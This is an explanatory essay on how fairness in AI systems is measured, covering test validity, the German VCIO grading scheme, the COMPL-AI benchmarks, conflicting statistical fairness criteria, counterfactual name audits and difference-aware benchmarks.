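Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is the consistency of its results under similar conditions. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. A generative model's answers depend on the wording of the prompt, so the company should repeat its test with reworded notes. It should also check that its raters agree with one another.

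Content validity concerns whether a test covers the whole construct and nothing else. The review test covers support for a pay rise but leaves out stereotyping, so its content validity is good for the narrow definition and poor for the original principle. Faulty test items are another threat, and Truong and colleagues cite research that found typos, missing words and groups that were not comparable in widely used benchmarks.

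Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. If a second panel of raters compared the paired reviews side by side and preferred the women's, the company would have reason to doubt its first result. Truong and colleagues cite actual cases in which different metrics for the same bias contradicted each other.

A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcomes they should. If the company tested each department's version of the chatbot separately, larger gaps should go with larger differences between women's and men's later pay rises. If they don't, the directors may be ignoring the reviews, and the score would be a poor guide to who loses money.

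Consequential validity concerns what happens once people use the measure. A developer could close the gap by making the chatbot give everyone a review worth exactly 4, but the reviews would then be useless. A measure can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Truong and colleagues describe research in which automatic toxic-language detectors flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content. A website that deleted everything these detectors flagged would silence some of the people most often targeted by abuse.

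Truong and colleagues argue that nobody should use an invalid measure, however reliable, cheap or convenient it is. This rule is sound for a test unrelated to what it is meant to measure, but most tests are valid for some purposes and not others. The review test, for example, would be a reasonable check on this company's chatbot but a poor basis for calling the underlying model fair to women.

### A tree from values to answers

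Some organisations have tried to assess a whole principle, using criteria, questions and a final grade. The best-developed example comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group in Germany, a team of researchers from several disciplines. It was led by VDE, an association for electrical engineering and information technology, and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. The group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced a model with four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables (VCIO).

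A value, such as justice, expresses a general concern. Criteria define when the value is fulfilled or violated. Indicators are questions that help establish whether a criterion is met, and observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. Together they form a tree. For example, one criterion under justice is "participatory procedures". One of its indicators is whether affected groups have a way to take part, and the possible answers are regularly, only once, or no. In the group's example, justice has five criteria and 18 indicators, most of them about bias. The example also covers the working conditions of the people who label training data.

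The group stresses that no level follows logically from the one above, so every level involves a moral choice. In its example of a lake, everyone may agree that the water should be good quality, but people who drink it want little phosphate, while people who fish want enough to feed the fish. The same phosphate reading is good by one criterion and bad by the other, and a better instrument would not resolve the conflict.

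### How F, A and A make C

In April 2022, VDE turned the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, titled *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022). It grades every answer from A (best) to G (worst) but sets no minimum grade for a product, though buyers and regulators can choose their own. It also replaces the value of justice with "fairness", which has three criteria: fairness during development (F1), working conditions and the supply chain (F2), and ecology (F3). In the 2020 model, environmental sustainability was a separate value.

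Each grade becomes a score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor averages the scores of the indicators under each criterion and rounds to a whole number, then averages and rounds the criterion scores the same way. A half rounds up, towards the worse grade, so an A and a B average to a B. Assessors can skip some questions if they don't apply.

Some indicators, called anchors, can override the average within a criterion. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it makes the whole criterion G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it makes the whole criterion A. With any other grade, an anchor counts like an ordinary indicator. No criterion can override the others when the three are combined into the fairness grade, so good grades for two criteria can always offset a very bad grade for the third, as the table shows.

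| Development | Supply chain | Ecology | Average score | Fairness grade | Grade of worst criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (5) | A (0) | A (0) | 1.67 | C | F |
| G (6) | A (0) | A (0) | 2 | C | G |
| C (2) | C (2) | C (2) | 2 | C | C |
| A (0) | G (6) | G (6) | 4 | E | G |

A developer that did nothing about fairness while building its system can still get a C if it monitors its suppliers and uses renewable energy, while one with an exemplary fairness process gets an E if it neglects its supply chain and has a poor environmental record. Someone who used the grade to choose a chatbot that treats women fairly could easily pick the wrong one.

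The averages also give the questions unequal weights. The criteria count equally, but F1 (fairness in development) has seven indicators and F2 (labour) has two. Before rounding and without anchors, each F1 question makes up 1/21 of the fairness grade and each F2 question makes up 1/6. If no outside workers labelled the data, the assessor can skip one of the F2 questions, and the other then makes up a third of the grade.

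The AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended against averaging results, as is done with school marks, where a B can make up for a D. It preferred minimum requirements, as in water quality ratings, where a bad phosphate level lowers the rating however good the salt level is. The group considered all the indicators necessary and none a substitute for another. It saw no benefit, for example, in checking a system for bias if nobody then deals with the bias. It acknowledged that minimum requirements give a developer little reason to improve anything but its weakest point, and suggested adding a plus sign to the grade for better results elsewhere.

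In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology revise the tree by inserting principles between values and criteria, because values describe desirable states while principles guide action. They also bring back justice as the value, because it is broader than fairness and includes human rights and equity. Criterion F1 now belongs to a principle of non-discrimination, and F3 to one of environmental protection. If an assessor graded each principle separately, a system could no longer make up for discrimination by using renewable energy. The researchers designed the extension around a robot that surveys radiological hazards and then tried it on a face-swapping system, so it is not yet a tested scheme for chatbots.

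### A European principle as five benchmarks

COMPL-AI tests the model itself. It is a set of benchmarks from researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, based on the principles in the European Union's AI Act. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) derive two requirements from the principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness": absence of bias, which concerns how a model represents groups, and absence of discrimination, which concerns how it behaves in concrete tasks. Three existing benchmarks measure bias and two measure discrimination.

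| Benchmark | Requirement | What the model does | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias | Bias | Assigns probabilities to offensive sentences that differ only in the group named | Similar probabilities for each group |
| BBQ | Bias | Answers questions about people from two groups | Answers that don't rely on prejudice |
| BOLD | Bias | Continues the openings of Wikipedia articles | Similar toxicity, sentiment and gendered language across groups |
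| DecodingTrust | Discrimination | Judges from personal details whether someone earns above a set amount | Similar results for men and women |
| FaiRLLM | Discrimination | Recommends 20 films by a given director | The same films whatever group the user belongs to |

Each result is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Guldimann and colleagues average the benchmark results within each requirement and then average the two requirements. They tested 12 models, all long since superseded, so the results below don't describe current models.

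| Model | RedditBias | BBQ | BOLD | Income | Films | Whole principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
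| Llama 3-8B | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Guldimann and colleagues conclude that almost all the models struggled with this principle, particularly with fairness. That conclusion depends heavily on the film test, where the best score was 0.41. On the income test, the only other measure of discrimination, all but one model scored above 0.8.

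The film score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two. Two lists of 20 that share ten films contain 30 different films, so they score 10/30, or 0.33. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.13 corresponds to four or five shared films. This is a large difference, but a different list need not be worse. A model whose answers vary by chance would also give different lists to two identical users. Comparing two lists for the same neutral user would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

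The income test can give a useless model a higher score than a perfectly accurate one. Its score is 1 minus the average of two gaps between men and women, one in how often the model predicts a high income and one in its error rates. A model that predicted a low income for everybody would have no gap of either kind and would score 1. If 30 percent of the men in the data and 10 percent of the women earn above the set amount, a model that got every person right would have a gap of 0.2 in its predictions and none in its errors, so it would score 0.9. Guldimann and colleagues leave accuracy out of this score because other parts of COMPL-AI measure what a model can do, but someone who looked only at the fairness score would not see the problem.

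The benchmarks for bias don't appear to measure a single construct either. Llama 2-7B had the lowest score on RedditBias and one of the higher scores on BBQ. Across the nine models with both scores, the correlation is about −0.4. Nine models are too few to show that the two tests are negatively related, but the correlation should be clearly positive if both measured the same thing well. An average of the two scores is hard to interpret.

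### What the five benchmarks leave out

The principle in the AI Act has two parts. Developers should avoid unfair biases and discriminatory impacts that the law prohibits, and they should include diverse actors and promote equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity. All five benchmarks cover only the first part, so a company could exclude women from its design team or price its chatbot beyond most people's reach without changing its score.

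The omission is clearer in an earlier statement of the principle by the EU's expert group on AI, summarised in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (Ivanov and Penchev, 2024). Under that statement, AI systems should be accessible to everyone regardless of disability, and developers should involve the people concerned throughout a system's life. No set of prompts could test whether developers meet the second requirement, because it concerns the developer's own practice. An assessor would have to ask about it, as in the German model.

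A benchmark can also be labelled with a principle it does not measure. Ivanov and Penchev label the datasets in their catalogue with the EU principles, and they assign "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" to GPQA, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score on GPQA shows that a model knows science but gives no evidence that it treats people fairly.

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They test a model on its own, outside any product built with it, and they chose to cover many requirements with a few benchmarks each. They also state that COMPL-AI is not an official audit, and that nobody can translate its scores into compliance with the Act until concrete standards exist.

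### Whether a test was done, and what it found

The German specification and COMPL-AI rely on different kinds of evidence. A process indicator records whether a developer took some step, such as testing for bias. An outcome indicator records what the test found. (The outcome here is a test result, which is still a long way from what later happens to people.)

All seven questions in the specification's criterion for fairness in development are about process. One asks whether metrics for fairness are in place. To get an A, a developer needs several metrics that match its definition of fairness, were developed with marginalised groups and are publicly documented. The grade doesn't depend on what the metrics show, so the company with the review-writing chatbot could publish its gap of 0.2 points, leave the chatbot unchanged, and still get an A. The 2020 model was slightly less focused on process,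 since the best answer to its question about training data required certain statistical measures of equality to be satisfied.

The AI Ethics Impact Group warned that judging only the process invites "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments, and leaves sensitive decisions to internal committees that outsiders can't observe. Requirements for the system itself are easier to verify and compare.

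Process indicators still have advantages. A general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can test, so a habit of looking for problems may protect people better than a good score on last year's benchmark. Questions about process also still apply after the model is updated, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested. And some wrongs do not show up in the results. Martin and colleagues give the example of a job applicant whom a system rejects because of gender after the applicant has already lost interest in the job. The rejection is discrimination even though it changes nothing for the applicant.

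The two kinds of indicator work best together, as the AI Ethics Impact Group recommended. A process indicator can show that the company chose its 200 sets of notes sensibly and consulted its female employees, and an outcome indicator can show that the gap was 0.2. An assessor could connect the two by also asking whether the company changed the chatbot after it found the gap, and whether a repeat test showed an improvement.

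### The moral choices in an average

Combining indicators into one grade requires deciding how much each one matters. Critics object that an average hides this decision in a formula that looks technical. Sahlgren (2023) argues in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* that a metric stands in for a moral principle and can guide a decision only if it has a clear threshold. Setting that threshold is a moral task. A framework with several metrics also needs an explicit rule for cases where they conflict, such as always satisfying one objective before considering the others.

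Guldimann and colleagues defend their simple average on the grounds that the AI Act does not rank any requirement above another. But an average lets a high score on one requirement make up for a low score on another. The lack of a ranking does not justify this, because requirements of equal rank may all be compulsory. For example, a car needs both brakes and headlights, and excellent headlights do not compensate for failed brakes.

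Equal weighting also gives some benchmarks more influence than others. When all five benchmarks run, the film test makes up a quarter of the score for the principle and BBQ a sixth, only because BBQ shares its requirement with two other tests. Within the film test, COMPL-AI uses a different rule, taking the lowest score within each of eight attributes, such as gender or religion, and then averaging those eight scores. A model that gave one gender an entirely different list from the neutral user, but scored perfectly on every other attribute, would score 7/8, or about 0.88.

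Missing data can also change a ranking. Guldimann and colleagues could not run RedditBias on the three closed models, so they left it out of those models' averages. Most of the other nine models had their lowest bias score on that test. Removing RedditBias from every model's average raises Llama 2-70B from 0.65 to 0.73, above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

The best reply to the critics is that the formulas and scores are public, so any reader who dislikes the weights can change them and recalculate the result. A committee that reads the same evidence and declares a system fair makes similar trade-offs, but outsiders can't recalculate its verdict. Truong and colleagues defend their own framework in a similar way, arguing that stating the assumptions behind a metric lets experts and affected communities debate them, though they don't claim that the framework settles moral disagreements.

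This reply is convincing for people who have the components and the time to examine them. It is weaker for a label meant to be understood at a glance, since a shopper who sees a C for fairness can't tell whether it came from three Cs or from an F and two As. Printing the three grades side by side would easily solve that problem. A developer that still wanted a single letter could adopt a rule like the ones Sahlgren describes, where the fairness grade can never be better than the grade for development, so an F for development and two As would give an F for fairness.

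## Equal treatment as a measurable criterion

Equal treatment looks the easiest to measure of the ideas that guidelines place under justice. An auditor runs the system on two groups and compares the results, but must first choose which results to compare. Researchers who study decisions such as lending have three main criteria for this, and a system can rarely satisfy all three.

### Three definitions from lending

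*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts dozens of proposed fairness measures into three criteria: independence, separation and sufficiency. Suppose a lender's software approves or refuses applicants from two groups, a and b. Let A be an applicant's group and Ŷ the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal). Y is what would happen if the applicant got the loan (1 for repayment, 0 for default). P(X | Z) is the probability of X among the cases where Z is true.

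Independence means that both groups have the same approval rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This does not depend on repayment. The textbook's objection is that a company could hire from two groups at the same rate but choose carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen employees would do worse on average, giving their group a bad record.

Separation means that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. For y = 0 and y = 1:

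P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)

Errors are then equally common in both groups. This criterion is only as reliable as the record of Y. Courts that want to predict who will commit another crime usually have data on who was arrested again. If the police arrest one group more readily, equal error rates measured against arrests will reproduce that unfairness.

Sufficiency means that a decision is equally informative about both groups. For ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1:

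P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = b)

One criterion for equal treatment in lending is that the share of approved applicants who repay is the same in every group, and so is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. For software that gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the closest equivalent is calibration within groups. In each group, for example, 70 percent of the people given a 70 percent chance of repaying should repay. Ordinary machine learning often achieves this without special effort, so a good result is weak evidence that the developer did anything about discrimination.

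### Why the three conflict

Suppose each group has 150 applicants, and 90 in group a and 60 in group b would repay. These shares, 60 and 40 percent, are the groups' base rates. The table shows three invented policies, each meeting one criterion.

| Policy | Group | Approved | Approval rate | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | a | 75 | 50% | 72% | 17% | 87% |
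| | b | 75 | 50% | 83% | 28% | 67% |
| Separation | a | 84 | 56% | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| | b | 66 | 44% | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Sufficiency | a | 100 | 67% | 89% | 33% | 80% |
| | b | 50 | 33% | 67% | 11% | 80% |

Under the sufficiency policy, 80 percent of approved applicants in each group repay, so an approval predicts repayment equally well in both. But a reliable borrower from group b has a 67 percent chance of getting a loan, compared with 89 percent for one from group a. The separation policy gives reliable borrowers in both groups equal chances, but the lender loses money more often on loans to group b and so has a reason to trust approvals in that group less.

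Better software would shrink these gaps, but it could not remove them unless it made no mistakes. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of approved applicants who repay, FNR (false negative rate) is the share of repayers who are refused, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of defaulters who are approved. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor differs. That factor is 90/60 = 1.5 for group a and 60/90 = 0.67 for group b, so the lender must approve defaulters from group a 2.25 times as often as defaulters from group b.

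Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. ProPublica was checking separation (equal error rates across groups) and the company was checking part of sufficiency (equal positive predictive value, or PPV), and both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal false negative rates would by themselves make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

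*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give probabilities. It considers three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out positive, and equal average scores across groups for those who turn out negative. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Coming close to meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge.

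Another way to see the conflict uses mutual information, written I(X;Z), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when they are unrelated. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives an identity that, in the notation used here, becomes:

I(A;Ŷ | Y) + I(A;Y) = I(A;Y | Ŷ) + I(A;Ŷ)

The first term on the left is the violation of separation, and the second is the difference in base rates. The terms on the right are the violations of sufficiency and independence. If base rates differ, the left side is above zero, so sufficiency and independence can't both hold.

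### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of these criteria were never requirements of fairness. If he is right, a lender with unequal groups need not be unfair to anybody. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses each label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions.

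Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, each room gets 10 heads from 20 people, so the base rates are equal. The predictions still differ in quality:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
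| Predicted heads that land heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The algorithm fails independence, separation and the yes-or-no version of sufficiency because the borderline cases happen to be in room B. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden examines, calibration within groups. He infers that the other ten are not necessary for fairness, though he accepts that violating them can be evidence that something is wrong.

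The inference is valid, since one fair system that breaks a rule shows that fairness doesn't require the rule. It is less clear how much this matters for real systems. A reply summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute grants that the criteria are not necessary for every system but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. In Hedden's example, the coins are correctly labeled and aren't affected by which room their holders are in. A bank has no such label for a borrower, and her group membership may have influenced her income, her credit history and the lender's records. An unequal error rate is therefore a much stronger reason for suspicion at a bank than in Hedden's example.

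Hedden's conclusion also leaves little to test in a chatbot, because the one criterion he keeps applies to probabilities, and a chatbot that drafts a reference letter doesn't usually produce any.

### The same criteria for generated text

In *Generalizing Fairness to Generative Language Models via Reformulation of Non-discrimination Criteria*, Sterlie, Weng and Feragen (2024) adapted all three criteria to text. They replaced the lender's decision with C, any property of the output that can be sorted into categories, such as a character's profession. Independence then means that C is unrelated to gender.

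To test this, they had GPT-4 write 3,000 anecdotes of 30 words, each about a person with a given profession. They measured the dependence between gender and profession by normalised mutual information, I(A;C) / √(H(A) × H(C)), where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. The result is 0 if gender and profession are independent and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible. GPT-4 scored 0.426. All its librarians were women and all its electricians were men. Every cafeteria attendant was a woman, compared with 51 percent in American labour statistics, and 93 percent of the mathematicians were men, compared with 61 percent in reality.

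A score of 0 would require every profession to have the same mix of men and women, so a model that copied the real workforce exactly would also fail. The comparison with labour statistics is stronger evidence of a problem than the score, because it shows that GPT-4 exaggerates existing differences.

Measuring separation and sufficiency requires a correct answer, which an anecdote doesn't have. Sterlie and colleagues therefore took 14 multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and wrote prompts in which a nurse gives one answer and a doctor another. They added that only one answer is correct and that "he" (or "she") is right, then asked who is right. The pronoun shouldn't affect the response, because the medical facts determine which answer is correct.

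| | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse is right, GPT-4 picks the doctor | 28% | 59% |
| Doctor is right, GPT-4 picks the nurse | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4 picks the nurse and is correct | 80% | 100% |

The first two rows test separation, and the third tests part of sufficiency. Both sets of results come from the same answers, but the largest gap is 31 points for separation and 20 for sufficiency. An auditor who tolerated gaps of up to 20 points could therefore pass or fail GPT-4 depending on the criterion.

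GPT-4 also got about 24 percent of the medical questions wrong when the prompt mentioned no nurse or doctor. That weakens the result, because someone who doesn't know the answer could sensibly treat "he" as a clue that the doctor is meant. A second experiment avoided this problem by using familiar tasks. In one example, a doctor and a nurse work together, "she" performs an operation, and GPT-4 has to say who performs it. Without pronouns, GPT-4 made no mistakes. With "she", it named the nurse all 50 times, and when "he" measured the patient's heart rate, it always named the doctor instead of the nurse. The pattern was the same for pilots and flight attendants. Of the six tasks, only the dental hygienist's was free of errors.

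These are clear failures, but they come from a model released in 2023, and they did not harm any actual nurses. Sterlie and colleagues also warn that sorting answers into categories discards tone, that a different template could change the results, and that a company could train its model to do well on these particular prompts.

### Changing one name

The pronoun experiments are counterfactual tests, which compare a model's outputs for prompts that differ only in a sign of group membership. Economists used this design long before chatbots existed. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs that differed in the applicant's name, and the CVs with names common among white Americans got more calls back.

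The design avoids the conflict described above. Because the auditor sends every CV under both names, qualifications are unrelated to group, the base rates are equal and I(A;Y) is zero. A model that ignores the name therefore satisfies independence, separation and sufficiency at once. The conflict returns when real applicants use the system, if their qualifications differ by group.

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot whether to interview an applicant. An auditor submits one CV 200 times as Emily's and 200 times as Lakisha's, two of the names from the original experiment. The chatbot recommends an interview 130 times for Emily (65 percent) and 112 times for Lakisha (56 percent), a difference of 9 percentage points. The margin of error is:

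1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35/200 + 0.56 × 0.44/200) ≈ 0.095

The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18.5 points, so the auditor can't rule out either chance or serious discrimination. With 1,000 samples for each name and the same percentages, the margin of error would fall to about 4.3 points, small enough to show that the two names get different treatment.

Comparing one CV under two names isn't enough to draw conclusions about Black and white applicants, so an auditor needs many CVs and many names. But if the auditor makes 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level, a model that treats everyone alike has about an 84 percent chance of failing at least one. Researchers correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. In its review of name-based audits, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain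 Management?* (2026) describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after this correction. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results about as much as the names did.

### What else a name changes

A name signals more than race or sex. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name can mix ancestry and class with other cultural cues. It can also suggest a region or, because names go in and out of fashion, an age. If a chatbot prefers Emily to Lakisha, it may be responding to race, an assumed class background, or both. The applicant loses the interview whatever the reason, so the reason matters less for judging the harm than for explaining it. An auditor who wants to attribute the preference to race specifically needs names that are similar in other ways.

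The effect may also come mostly from how names are split into tokens, and have little to do with people. An unusual name may take up several tokens, which can affect the calculation differently from a single-token name. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of search models, used 60 names, 44 of which split into more than one token. As controls, it also replaced Emily with an invented word such as "Zephyrox", "dedicated" with "committed", and Harvard with Stanford. If changing an adjective moved a score as much as changing the name, the name result would be poor evidence of racial bias. The controls aren't perfectly neutral, since universities have social associations too.

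The effect of a small edit is easier to see when the decision was close. The log odds of "yes" are the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). An edit that raises them by 0.4 moves a 50 percent chance of "yes" to about 60 percent, but a 99 percent chance only to 99.3 percent. An auditor drawing 200 samples would almost certainly miss the second change. Testing only outstanding CVs could therefore reveal no bias in a model that discriminates when applicants are borderline. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares log odds directly, which reduces this problem but requires access to the model's probabilities.

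Supposedly matched prompts can also differ by accident. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined a test set in which a scenario about military recruits describes a 60-year-old white woman as "elderly" and a 60-year-old Black woman as "young". If a model selected the Black recruit, the reason might be her race or the word "young". Filling a fixed template by computer prevents this mistake but makes the prompts less natural.

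### Fair equality of chances

A counterfactual test holds everything constant except the group. Outside a test, people differ in many ways, and someone has to say which differences can justify better treatment. Fair equality of chances, the principle that Truong and colleagues apply to generative AI, gives that decision a place in the definition. A system h satisfies it if, for every level d of the morally decisive factors and any two values s and s′ of the morally arbitrary ones:

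Fʰ(· | s, d) = Fʰ(· | s′, d)

Fʰ is the distribution of the benefit or harm that the system produces, so people with equal claims must have equal prospects of receiving that benefit or harm. The idea comes from theories of equality of opportunity in political philosophy, which separate a person's circumstances from their effort. Truong and colleagues replace effort with a broader category that can include needs, rights or merit.

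Requiring the whole distribution to match is stricter than requiring equal averages. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) gives an earlier version for predictive systems that compares only expected benefit. Suppose a chatbot's answers to women all deserve 4 points out of 5, while half of its answers to men deserve 3 and half deserve 5. The averages are equal, so the system passes the earlier version, but it fails the newer one because only men risk getting an answer that deserves a 3.

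The principle also helps to explain the disagreement about loans. If the benefit is approval and everyone has an equal claim to it, fair equality of chances reduces to independence. If the people who would repay have a stronger claim, it reduces to separation. To choose between the two, the lender must therefore decide who deserves a loan, and data on past loans can't settle that question. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) similarly argues that the observed make-up of the workforce doesn't show which of the influences behind it were decisive and which were arbitrary.

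Truong and colleagues discuss paid subscriptions as a possible decisive factor. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 percent of questions correctly for subscribers and 70 percent for everyone else, and that 60 percent of students from richer families subscribe but only 20 percent of students from poorer families do. Subscribers get the same quality whatever their background, and so do non-subscribers, so the chatbot meets the equal treatment criterion if payment is decisive. But overall, the richer students get correct answers to 82 percent of their questions (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70) and the poorer students to 74 percent. If payment is not a good reason for better answers, family income makes an arbitrary difference of 8 percentage points.

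The right verdict depends on the use. Few people would object if subscribers could generate more holiday pictures. The objection is much stronger if a school relies on the chatbot for homework help, because pupils need correct answers regardless of what their parents can pay. The school could fix this by buying every pupil a subscription, which would remove the link between parents' income and the quality of the answers.

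Truong and colleagues suggest that a system designed for writing might reasonably favour users who communicate clearly, but it would be hard to defend a maths tutor that gave fluent writers better answers. Two pupils who ask how to solve 2x + 3 = 11, one in polished English and one in a learner's English, need the same help. A tester could write 200 such questions in both styles, without changing the mathematics, and have teachers grade the explanations. A consistent gap in quality would be unfair, at least where the learner's meaning was clear.

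A writing tutor can justifiably give different feedback to pupils with different levels of fluency, because fluency is part of what they want to learn. A beginner may need help with verb endings, and an advanced writer with the structure of an argument. But lower fluency doesn't justify careless feedback. The tester should therefore measure how useful the feedback is to each pupil, because a measure of how sophisticated it sounds would always favour the advanced writer.

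### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

Most tests of language models leave no room for decisive factors. When Truong and colleagues took apart three widely used measures of stereotyping, they found that all three assume every group warrants equal treatment. This invites an objection to equal treatment as a criterion:

1. A test of this kind counts any difference between groups as a fault.
2. In some cases the facts, the law or the context make group membership relevant, so the right answers differ.
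3. A model that answers those cases correctly therefore loses points, and a model that ignores groups gets full marks.
4. So a perfect score on such a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and good evidence supports the first. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. The second premise needs only one convincing example, such as American law requiring men but not women to register for a military draft. A model that says otherwise is mistaken.

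Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each to measure what the other tests miss. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats both groups the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that facts or laws settle the answer, and cover the religious make-up of countries, the make-up of occupations, American discrimination law and grounds for asylum. The other four are normative, meaning that the answer depends on values, and cover which assumption about a person would be more harmful, which offensive phrase is worse, which groups deserve extra effort in recruitment, and who should avoid wearing a culturally significant costume.

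Each benchmark produces two scores:

| | Picks the right group | Picks the wrong group | Says there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where groups differ | A | B | C |

| | Picks one group | Picks the other group | Says there is no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions where they don't | D | E | F |

DiffAware = A/(A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A/(A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences between groups that a model identifies correctly. CtxtAware falls when the model reports differences that don't exist. On a test with 1,000 questions where groups differ and 1,000 where they don't, a model that identifies 600 real differences and reports 300 false ones scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 600/900, or 0.67, on CtxtAware. A model that always singles out a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random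 guessing gives one third on both.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two established fairness tests, scoring between 0.95 and 1, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models scored higher on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their DiffAware scores, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said that women were over-represented in an occupation would change its answer to "neither" when told to be fair.

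Newer work suggests that models often have this ability but don't use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna, on the four normative benchmarks. They propose that models facing a hard question about fairness fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same. In their remedy, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark. They also identified neurons associated with each kind of treatment. Switching off the neurons for one kind lowered the score for that kind far more than switching off random neurons did.

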